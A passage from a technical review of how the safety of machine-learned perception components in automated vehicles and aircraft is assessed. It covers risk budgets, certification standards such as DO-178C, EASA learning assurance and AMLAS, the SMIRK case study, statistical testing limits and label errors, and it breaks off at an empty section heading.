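*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates a vehicle's total risk by multiplying the frequency, crash probability and severity of consequences for each scenario in the operational design domain (ODD), then adding up the products. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) describe the requirements this kind of analysis should produce for the perception component. For each driving situation, they should state the detection range and set limits on uncertainty and timing that keep the crash risk reasonable.

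In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) carried out such a derivation for PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar data (laser distance measurements). They considered a single hazard, a stopped car ahead. If the network misses the car for long enough, the automated vehicle interrupts its braking and hits it.

The derivation starts with the physics of approaching a stopped car. At 40 km/h, a 0.48-second interruption in tracking that car at the worst moment is enough to cause a crash, even with emergency braking afterwards. At ten frames a second, this rounds up to five frames. The tracking program drops a car only after the network has missed it in nine consecutive frames, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. The approach lasts at most 55 frames.

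Salay and colleagues then tested the network on recordings from a small German city in clear summer daylight. They counted only failures to detect the car directly ahead, because other errors do not contribute to this hazard.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Car ahead missed | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
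| Resulting bound on the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Weighting these bounds by how often each kind of scene occurs gives a chance of about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of that chance, even though the network did slightly better in them, because the sample of only 67 frames leaves a wide margin of uncertainty. More tests in crowded scenes could lower the bound considerably without any change to the network.

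Salay and colleagues calculated a crash rate by assuming a stopped car at every junction, a junction every 500 metres, and a crash whenever the network misses 14 frames. This gives an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. The vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the bound corresponds to about one crash in 125 hours of driving. Most of the assumptions are pessimistic, so the true rate could be much lower, but a developer could not use this bound to support a target anywhere near 10⁻⁷ per hour.

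The calculation optimistically assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues accept that this fails for unusual cars, which the network may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were never recognised, those cars alone would cause ten times as many crashes as the bound allows.

A complete derivation would need a similar calculation for every hazard. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from an American list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and using the remaining 0.6% to estimate what the analysis leaves out. As they acknowledge, this assumes that data on crashes by human drivers also apply to automated vehicles. The assumption is doubtful, because a network can fail to detect a car that any attentive driver would see.

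Burton and colleagues connect the two levels with contracts. A contract lists assumptions, such as a minimum camera signal quality, and the performance the network must deliver when they hold. It has to define who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the network must detect them, and how much of the person may be hidden, because "detect a pedestrian on the road" is too vague. Components that combine several sensors or check detections over time can then rely on the stated performance.

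Burton and colleagues give an example of an acceptance criterion that requires correct detections with a sufficiently high score in 95% of cases, and errors spread equally across all scenarios. They do not calculate the 95% from a crash rate, although Salay and colleagues' method would allow this. Requiring an equal spread of errors is still useful, because a network can have a good average and yet miss most pedestrians in a particular group.

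### Can a net reduction in harm be unacceptable?

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued at length against judging automated vehicles by total harm alone. He and Widen, a law professor, accept positive risk balance as a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, because a lower total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. They quote an example from the researcher Noah Goodall in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, so total deaths fall by 900 but pedestrians gain nothing.

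The same problem can arise inside a component's budget. The invented network may miss one encounter in 1,000. If 1% of the pedestrians use wheelchairs, it could miss one wheelchair user in 20 and one other pedestrian in 2,000 and still meet that limit. It would then be 100 times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as any other pedestrian.

Koopman and Widen also argue that a vehicle's good statistics should not excuse negligent driving by a computer driver. Courts judge the particular case, so a human driver who has saved many lives is still liable for running a red light and killing someone.

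Their third concern is recurrent defects. American regulators usually order recalls because of a specific dangerous behaviour, such as Tesla cars rolling through stop signs, rather than because a model's overall crash rate is too high. Koopman (2024) therefore extends the definition of risk to cover a "pattern of losses" as well as single losses, citing a Tesla recall linked to 956 crashes and 29 deaths.

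Net figures can look good even when the learned component makes driving more dangerous. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet that has 10% fewer deaths than average only because every vehicle has automatic emergency braking, even though switching on the computer driver increases the risk. They call this a risk subsidy. A developer can check for it by comparing the same vehicle with the computer driver on and off.

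Defenders of positive risk balance reply that people also die when deployment is delayed. According to Koopman and Widen, Kalra and Groves argued for the RAND Corporation in 2017 that vehicles only 10% safer than human drivers should go into use, because more people would die while waiting for near-perfect ones. Koopman writes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that proponents also complain that critics expect perfection and will blame the industry for every remaining death while ignoring the deaths it prevents.

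Some advocates also add a margin to the comparison. Because the average distance between fatal car collisions on German motorways has varied from year to year, between 591 and 782 million kilometres, they propose a target two standard deviations above the average, with a further safety factor for uncertainty about the design. The margin makes an increase in total harm less likely but does not change who suffers the remaining harm.

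Koopman proposes several limits and would require a vehicle to meet every one, however well it does on the others. Besides positive risk balance, they include no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users, competent defensive driving, and no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall. Once a vehicle meets them all, Koopman sees no reason to delay its deployment until it is perfect.

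Koopman acknowledges that these extra limits may mean saving fewer lives at first. For someone who cares only about the number of deaths, that is a decisive objection. Koopman replies partly by appealing to fairness and partly by predicting that the public will reject vehicles with an obvious pattern of victims, whatever the total number of deaths. The prediction is plausible, but its main support is a thought experiment in which American road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year and every victim is a child on a school crossing. Koopman stresses that the scenario is not a forecast.

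The argument about groups is the easiest to apply to a learned component. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) combines two kinds of acceptance criteria in one safety argument: global criteria for a vehicle's combined performance and criteria for individual scenarios. A developer could likewise keep the overall limit of one miss in 1,000 and add a limit for wheelchair users. Each added limit needs its own test data, which may be scarce for small groups.

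### How safe the public wants automated vehicles to be

Survey evidence suggests that many people want self-driving vehicles to be more than slightly safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a 2019 study by Liu, Yang and Xu in which people would tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but the vehicles would have to be about a hundred times as safe for the risk to be broadly acceptable. Koopman also cites an early 2025 American Automobile Association survey in which a majority still feared self-driving vehicles, but a failure rate can't be derived from that result.

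The choice between these levels affects how often the network may miss a critical encounter. If the 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour in the invented example were the human rate, the network in a vehicle 10% safer than a human driver could miss at most one critical encounter in about 1,100. The limit would be one in 4,000 to 5,000 for a vehicle four to five times as safe, and one in 100,000 for a vehicle a hundred times as safe, unless the vehicle's other defences also improved.

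## Evidence from the development process

Developers justify aircraft software largely by how they built and checked it. A safety assessment assigns the software a design assurance level (DAL) based on the harm a failure could cause. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets the objectives developers must meet at that level. The levels correspond to five classes of hazard, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*.

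| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statements, decisions, and the separate effect of each condition (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

Many objectives concern the intermediate products of development. For example, the source code must comply with the low-level requirements. The higher levels also require more independence. At level A, someone other than the author must do the checking for 30 objectives, compared with 5 at level C.

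The last column concerns structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. Statement coverage of the warning takes one test that sets it off. Decision coverage takes a second test, in which the warning does not sound. MC/DC takes three tests, which must show that altitude and gear position can each change the outcome on their own.

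Engineers derive tests from the requirements. If the tests don't run some of the code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody requested. Coverage and traceability together give a reviewer reason to believe that the software does what its requirements describe and little else.

### What happens to the objectives when a network is trained

Traceability fails first, for the reasons Aravantinos and Diehl gave in 2018. The FAA also considers the links between levels of requirements "broken" in a learned component.

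Structural coverage loses its purpose for neural networks. Cheng and colleagues found that a single test can satisfy MC/DC, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer extend the point to structural coverage in general in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Coverage can expose an unwanted function in a conventional program, where the function may sit in a branch that no test reaches, but a network produces wanted and unwanted behaviour with the same weights, so testing leaves no unexercised part for engineers to find.

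Neural networks also make failure analysis harder. Engineers normally list the ways an item can fail and trace the effects of each. The FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a network's anomalous behaviour in advance. It suggests extensive stress tests of the network, followed by further tests of the system and the aircraft.

Training also adds a step that conventional software lacks. Engineers train the network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small computer in the aircraft, for example by rounding the weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that differences between the two environments can subtly change the results.

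Much of DO-178C still applies to the software that runs the network. Engineers can review that code, control its versions, measure its speed and trace it to a description of the network. A reviewer can therefore confirm that the aircraft's computer runs the network with the specified weights, but not that the network will recognise a runway.

### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) shifted scrutiny from code to data and training, an approach it called learning assurance. In a paper that Aviation Today (2021) quoted, EASA described the main challenge as guaranteeing that a network trained on samples will perform adequately on new operational data. Developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network meets its requirements, generalises to new inputs and is robust to disturbances.

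Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. Developers specify the network's task and operating conditions, collect and check data, train the network and verify it on separate data. They then convert it into software for the aircraft's computer, verify that version and test it within the system. Kurd, Kelly and Austin's 2006 lifecycle was also W-shaped, but in it analysts checked a trained network by converting it back into readable rules.

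Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper (March 2024) sets detailed objectives for learning assurance, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise. Developers must define data quality, including completeness and correct labels, and check the data against that definition. They must measure the network's performance on independent data that reflect operational conditions. They must also document any conversion of the trained network and show that the conversion does not degrade its behaviour. Developers who want credit for the training process must also qualify the training tools, but EASA prefers them to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the finished, fixed network. Learning assurance is a prescribed process, but many of its activities produce evidence about the product.

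One objective, LM-04, calls for quantified generalisation bounds. Such a bound limits how much higher a network's error rate can be on new inputs than on its training data. In a simple version, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent training examples and M is the number of different networks that training could have produced. SMIRK's detector shows how weak this can be. It has about 7.5 million weights, so if each takes 32 bits, M is 2 to the power of 240 million. Its developers trained it on roughly 110,000 images. The bound comes to about 27, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Lowering it to one percentage point would take more than 800 billion images.

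Fresh test data help far more. If the developers fix the network before they test it, the bound has to cover only that one network (M = 1). About 23,000 independent images are then enough to show, with 99% confidence, that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate. Theorists have found much tighter bounds for some networks, but Bezzecchi and colleagues still expect applicants to combine theory with extensive testing.

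EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in a notice of proposed amendment (NPA 2025-07), in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation.

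In June, EASA (2026) released proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment, with the consultation closing on 12 August. The proposal extends the technical guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which there may be no person present during the operation. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still describes AI assurance in terms of representative, correctly labelled data and verified performance, generalisation and robustness. It adds that assurance effort should match the safety risk and the reliance placed on the system.

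Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an approach in which EASA, despite the wider scope, initially accepts only networks trained offline on labelled data, and none at levels A or B. Developers also cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

### The draft standard and the American position

European and American regulators both accept DO-178C, so a developer can use the same evidence for both. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, has been working on an equivalent for machine learning, to be called ED-324 or ARP6983. The new standard keeps DO-178C for ordinary software and adds a layer for the network and its data processing. According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only networks that learn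 offline from labelled data and perform functions at level C or below.

The standard is still unpublished. A first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and supporting material is due in mid-2027. EASA had already worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking.

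The slides treat a deployed network as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. They do not reconcile these views. In conventional software, a known wrong output is a defect that engineers record and can usually correct. A network that meets its requirements may still be wrong in one case in 100, and nobody can list those cases beforehand. The system's safety assessment therefore needs the error rate as well as a verdict that the network is qualified.

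The FAA starts from individual projects. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change, and treats learning AI as a research topic. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI because they require designers to show that a system performs its intended function and that they have dealt with its failures. But it considers the existing software guidance inadequate, and uses an "issue paper" to agree with each applicant on acceptable evidence. The AIA, an American industry association, is more optimistic and expects current certification to be largely suitable for learned AI.

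Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case in which Collins Aerospace built a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. The function was at level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the data and training, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can demonstrate compliance.

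This was a favourable case for a learned component. Unlike developers of a pedestrian detector, the engineers already had a conventional algorithm, so they could in principle compare its recommendations with the learned component's on as many flights as they liked.

The FAA has also objected to the draft standard's emphasis on development processes over evaluation of the deployed network. It has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence:

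- how closely outputs match the expected ones
- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
- the expected error in use
- statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

Only the last is mainly about the development data. The FAA had not issued these expectations as a draft policy for public comment by late September 2026, when its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no documents.

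### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the York method, covers much of the same work but organises it around a safety case. Each stage produces artefacts, such as a data set or test report, and ends with an argument based on them. The developer makes each argument by filling in a template written in Goal Structuring Notation. The method has 34 artefacts, including the templates.

| Stage | Main artefacts | What the argument has to establish |
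|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, environment and component; safety requirements for the component | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in the stated environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the network; results of checking them | These requirements control the component's contribution to the hazards |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate |
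| 4. Learning | Trained network; development log; internal test results | The developers made sound choices, and the network meets its requirements on internal test data |
| 5. Verification | Independent test results; verification log | The network also meets them on data that had no influence on training |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests; log of erroneous behaviour | The system remains safe with the network installed |

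The scoping argument is at the top of the component's safety case, and the other arguments support it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* explicitly assumes that engineers have allocated the right safety requirements to the component. The safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption.

The second stage turns a requirement about people and roads into one that engineers can measure. In the method's example, a vehicle 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct position. For the network, this means that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

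If the network fails verification, developers may need to return to earlier stages to collect more data, retrain the network or reconsider the requirements. They should then obtain fresh verification data, because the failed test has influenced the new design.

### SMIRK's complete argument

Borg and colleagues produced every AMLAS artefact for SMIRK, their system that brakes for pedestrians in simulation. Twelve of SMIRK's requirements concern the learned component. It must detect pedestrians, locate them to within 50 centimetres, process at least ten images a second, and work for people of any size and appearance in any upright pose. The requirements do not cover people sitting or lying on the road.

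The team wrote 20 requirements for the data stage. They based the mix of pedestrians on fatal accidents in Sweden, then increased the share of women to reduce a possible gender bias. The full data set is 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children. Automated checks confirmed properties such as the range of distances and the positions of pedestrians in the image.

Balance in the full data set is weak evidence of balance in the part used for training. The team put each simulated figure in only one of the three data sets, because the figures varied so little that sharing them would have made the tests too easy. The training data therefore had no construction workers or children, although the operational design domain includes both. The full data set could satisfy a requirement to represent every type of pedestrian even though the network learned from only three figures.

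An independent company ran the verification tests. They covered the pedestrian detector alone and then the detector with SMIRK's second network, the anomaly check.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
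| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. Some were pyramids mistaken for pedestrians, and others were distant children with poorly fitting boxes. The anomaly check rejected all the pyramids and brought the false detection rate within the limit, but it also rejected real pedestrians, making misses within 50 metres almost 18 times as frequent.

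The anomaly check added 2,762 missed images, and 2,546 of them showed the construction worker. Over all distances, the miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8% for the construction worker but only from 0.11% to 0.13% for the businesswoman. The likely reason is that the work clothes differed from those of the three people used to train the network. Within 50 metres, the complete component missed 249 images of the child and at least ten times as many of the construction worker, although Borg and colleagues examine children as the most troublesome group.

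Once SMIRK rejects an object, it continues to treat that object as an anomaly whatever later frames contain. If it wrongly rejected a construction worker in one frame, the car would not brake automatically for that person for the rest of the encounter. The car braked in time in all four basic system tests with the construction worker figure, so these tests did not reveal the problem.

The test behind the last row of the table is looser than the written requirement. The requirement is that in 99% of five-frame sequences the component misses a pedestrian in no more than one frame, so at most 1% of sequences may contain two or more misses. The verification report uses a limit of 3%. The complete component, at 2.3%, passes the test but fails the written requirement, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets all requirements.

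SMIRK never braked for a simple shape in the system tests, but this is limited evidence that it would avoid ghost braking on a real road. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that nothing appears in the simulated scenes unless a script puts it there, so the scenes contained very few kinds of object other than pedestrians. The shapes also shared one simplified radar signature. The team regard it as an open question how to specify such negative examples for simulated data.

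The team report two further gaps. The anomaly check could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range, so they switched it off within 10 metres. The project also largely removed the record of who had contributed what, because the industrial partners feared liability. The team accept that this weakens the validity of their work. The loss is serious for a process-based argument, since an assessor may need to know whether a competent and independent person did each task.

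### What process evidence can show

The main objection to process evidence, which Kurd, Kelly and Austin made in 2006, is that compliance reveals little about behaviour. SMIRK supports this objection, because a single documented process produced a component that missed the construction worker about 30 times as often as the businesswoman. An assessor who had only the list of completed activities could not have predicted either miss rate.

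Defenders of process evidence can reply that prescribed activities rule out known causes of failure. For example, a pedestrian walking at 1 metre per second moves only 10 centimetres between consecutive frames from SMIRK's camera. If the developers had divided the frames at random, almost identical images would have ended up in both the training set and the set used to tune the detector, inflating the scores. The development log records that they kept all frames from a sequence together. Checking the converted network can also rule out damage during conversion, and reviewing the data can reveal a missing type of pedestrian before training.

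This reply is strongest when the activity addresses a specific failure and someone checks that it worked. It does not cover causes nobody has thought of. Activities can also miss the faults they are meant to find, as the 1% and 3% limits show. But the detailed record lets an outsider discover that discrepancy. If Borg and colleagues had published only their conclusion that SMIRK met its requirements, readers would have had no way to question it.

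A sound development process may also justify more confidence in a component before testing begins, but an assessor who wants to rely on that confidence has to express it as a probability. DO-178C provides no way to convert a software level into a probability. It states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate, so an engineer cannot use "level A" in a calculation like the measured failure rate of a hardware part.

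Aviation's safety record offers some empirical support for disciplined development. The FAA attributes the record to clear responsibilities, systematic engineering, thorough testing and analysis, and the management of risks in service, so the record does not show the effect of DO-178C's objectives alone. It is also weaker evidence for learned components, because the conventional software behind it was developed with the help of traceability and structural coverage, which do not work for trained weights.

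Measuring the effect of learning assurance would require failure counts from many components developed with different degrees of rigour. Nobody can yet collect these counts for ED-324, because it has not been finalised. Even after that, the data would accumulate slowly. If ten components each flew for a million hours, and each failed dangerously once in ten million hours on average, they would have about one dangerous failure between them.

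## Evidence from black-box testing

Random testing can provide a failure rate, which development records lack. Engineers draw inputs from the operational profile, run the component on each and count the failures. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) that a developer can claim depends on the number of tests and the confidence an assessor wants.

### How many tests a claim needs

If the true pfd is p, one test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the pfd is at most p, a developer needs so many tests that a component exactly at the limit would pass them all no more than 5% of the time. Writing α for that 5%, the condition is

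(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

The claim can still be supported after a failure, but doing so takes more tests. The table shows the total number of tests needed at 95% confidence.

| Claim | No failures | One failure | Ten failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| pfd at most 10⁻² | 299 | about 470 | about 1,700 |
| pfd at most 10⁻³ | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 17,000 |
| pfd at most 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 170,000 |

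*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives a rule of thumb that 3 × 10ˣ failure-free demands support a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻ˣ at 95% confidence, and 4.6 × 10ˣ support it at 99%. The same rule applies to hours of continuous operation. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the usual limit for catastrophic failures in airliners, at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years.

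Strictly speaking, the 5% describes the test procedure and not an assessor's belief, but the difference hardly matters here. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) shows that an assessor who starts by treating every pfd as equally likely needs exactly one test fewer to reach the same level of confidence.

Requiring zero failures also means rejecting many good components. A network whose pfd is half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore limits both the risk of accepting a bad component and the risk of rejecting a good one. Its example is a true failure rate of half the limit. With about 19,500 tests and up to 12 permitted failures, such a network would pass about four times in five, and the claim of 10⁻³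 would still hold at 95% confidence.

### Starting again after a failure

Littlewood and Wright's example is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The operator offered to run 5,000 simulated demands to show that the probability of failure on demand was no worse than 10⁻³. For 99% confidence, 4,603 demands without a failure would have been enough, or 6,636 with one failure. But no regulator would license a reactor with a known fault, so after a failure the developers would have to find the fault, remove it and test again.

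Littlewood and Wright show that making the repaired system pass the whole test from the beginning can be too lenient, because it ignores the evidence from the first failure. By their calculation, a system that fails on its 1,000th demand should then complete another 5,635 without failing, while one that first fails on the 4,602nd needs only 2,033 more. Any system will also eventually pass if the original test is repeated often enough. One with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ passes about one attempt in 100, even without repairs.

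Littlewood and Wright assume that the repair does not make the software worse. This is a much stronger assumption for a neural network, because engineers cannot correct a single fault in isolation. They have to retrain the network, which can change its answer to any input, including those it used to get right. The count of successful tests therefore has to start again for the retrained network, and the assessment must still take the earlier failure into account.

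### What testing cannot show

In 1993 two pairs of researchers argued that nobody could demonstrate the failure rates that the most critical software needs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

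t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing first. Strong prior confidence can reduce the amount of testing, but the observer must have good grounds for that confidence.

The requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

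Finding and removing faults does not close the gap either, because the frequent faults appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one military control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, they calculated that 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years before engineers could expect one failure.

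They also considered several separately written programs that vote on each output. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure. Engineers would have to assume independence, which experiments with such programs had already contradicted.

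Testing can still support modest claims, especially for functions the system rarely uses. Butler and Finelli compared systems with the same reliability target, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, but one that receives an input once a month would need 16 days. They warned that tests of systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer than a tenth of a second, and that someone has to check each answer.

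Littlewood and Strigini cite a British nuclear guideline that forbids assuming a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. Later authors often credited them with setting a fixed limit of this kind. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they denied this and explained that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. By then, fast computers had made very long tests practical, so doubts about the test equipment, and about the person or mechanism that judges whether an answer is correct, had become more important.

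Some engineers cited the 1993 results to defend aircraft software rules that do not require a failure probability, arguing that nobody could demonstrate one. Others rejected probabilities for design faults altogether. Littlewood and Strigini reply that if a calculation shows little reason for confidence before a system enters service, people need to know that. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, consider probabilities particularly suitable for learned components, whose behaviour is uncertain in any case.

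A pedestrian detector is among the hardest systems to test if every camera frame counts as a demand. Counting only each critical encounter with a pedestrian as a demand makes the claim much more modest. Supporting the invented limit of one missed encounter in 1,000 takes 2,995 encounters without a miss. But if critical encounters occur once in 1,000 hours of driving, as in that example, engineers would need about 3 million hours to collect them. This is why developers use recorded, staged or simulated encounters, and why the conditions behind the formula matter.

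### Tests that match actual use

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) sets out the main conditions: the component stays fixed, something judges every answer correctly, and the tests come from the operational profile. Even a small departure from that profile can hide a failure. Ladkin describes software that stops performing its safety function when a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurs in the test records but occasionally does in a new application, the software will fail there, even though the two sets of inputs are otherwise identical.

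A limited mismatch between the inputs in testing and in use is tolerable if engineers know its size. If no kind of input is more than five times as common in use as in the tests, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) in use is at most five times the pfd under test conditions. Supporting a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁴ in use then takes about 150,000 successful tests. If the tests leave out some kind of input, engineers cannot use them to put a limit on how often the component fails on it.

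*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that developers often have test cases that do not follow the modelled distribution of operating conditions. They may have collected images where it was convenient to drive, or added difficult ones on purpose. Both practices can be useful, but the share of failures among such images is not a probability of failure on demand (pfd).

### Frames from the same video

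At ten frames a second, 30,000 frames take only 50 minutes to record. If the detector made no mistakes on them and an engineer treated every frame as a separate test, the recording would support a pfd of 10⁻⁴. But if the recording shows 300 pedestrians for ten seconds each, and the detector tends either to recognise a person throughout or not at all, the engineer has only 300 tests, enough for a claim of 10⁻² per encounter.

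Failures in video tend to persist. *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (2026) evaluates SAM 3, a model that outlines objects and follows them through a video, by counting runs of consecutive bad frames. The paper focuses on runs of at least a second because shorter ones often end by themselves. *Following the Flow* (2026) reports that several existing detectors of small moving objects succeed only in short stretches separated by long gaps.

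Safety calculations still often assume that errors are independent. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) starts from a requirement that an aircraft's detector fail to confirm an airport sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxiing operations. It converts this into a permitted miss rate per image using the binomial formula, which treats misses on different images as independent. If misses came in runs, that limit would be too lenient.

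Zhao and colleagues report a belief among researchers that dependence between demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare, though they ask for more work on the question. The belief is reasonable for a reactor, where emergencies are far apart, but hard to defend for images taken a tenth of a second apart.

### Wrong labels

The "oracle" in a test is the reference for judging whether each answer is correct. For image networks, it is normally a label assigned by a person, so it can be wrong.

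Suppose that 1% of the labels in a set of 30,000 images are wrong and the network's true pfd is 10⁻⁴. The network makes about three real mistakes, but it also appears to fail on about 300 images where it is right and the label is wrong. Subtracting the expected 300 does not isolate the real mistakes, because the number of wrong labels could easily be 17 higher or lower by chance.

Engineers can recheck the 300 or so images on which the network and the label disagree. This removes false alarms caused by wrong labels, but it does not find failures where the network and the label are both wrong. If the labellers overlooked 1% of the pedestrians, nobody will notice when the network misses the same people. The true pfd exceeds 10⁻⁴ if the network misses more than one in 100 of these overlooked pedestrians. SMIRK's detector missed 22% of partly hidden pedestrians. At that rate, the undetected failures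 alone would be 22 times the claimed pfd. To support the claim, engineers would also have to recheck the images on which the network and the label agree.

Recent audits suggest that 1% is optimistic for many well-known test sets.

| Test set | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | About 12% of labels wrong |
| CIFAR-10, small images in 10 classes | 0.8% of labels wrong |
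| KITTI, street scenes | At least 18% of pedestrian labels missing or inaccurate |
| Cityscapes, street scenes | 11.1% of visible objects unlabelled |

The ImageNet figure comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which relabelled all 50,000 validation images. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, although the original labels allow only one. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) and is based on about 50 human votes per image.

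The KITTI figure is from Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*. They also tested programs that search for label errors, and found that even the best missed up to 66% of them. In a larger study, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four sets of images. The objects missing from the original labels were mainly small, partly hidden or crowded together, and detectors are likely to miss such objects too. Better labels changed the detectors' scores but left their ranking mostly the same, so a flawed test set may be good enough for choosing the best network and still be useless for estimating its pfd.

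Labels can still be missing or disputed after careful relabelling. In Cityscapes, 3.8% of visible objects were still unlabelled afterwards. Guo compared two independent relabellings of ImageNet and found that they agreed for only 86% of the images on whether the original label was right.

Label errors also make up a growing share of apparent failures as networks improve. Guo examined the 1,892 ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object in which no classifier recognised anything.

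### Test sets that developers use repeatedly

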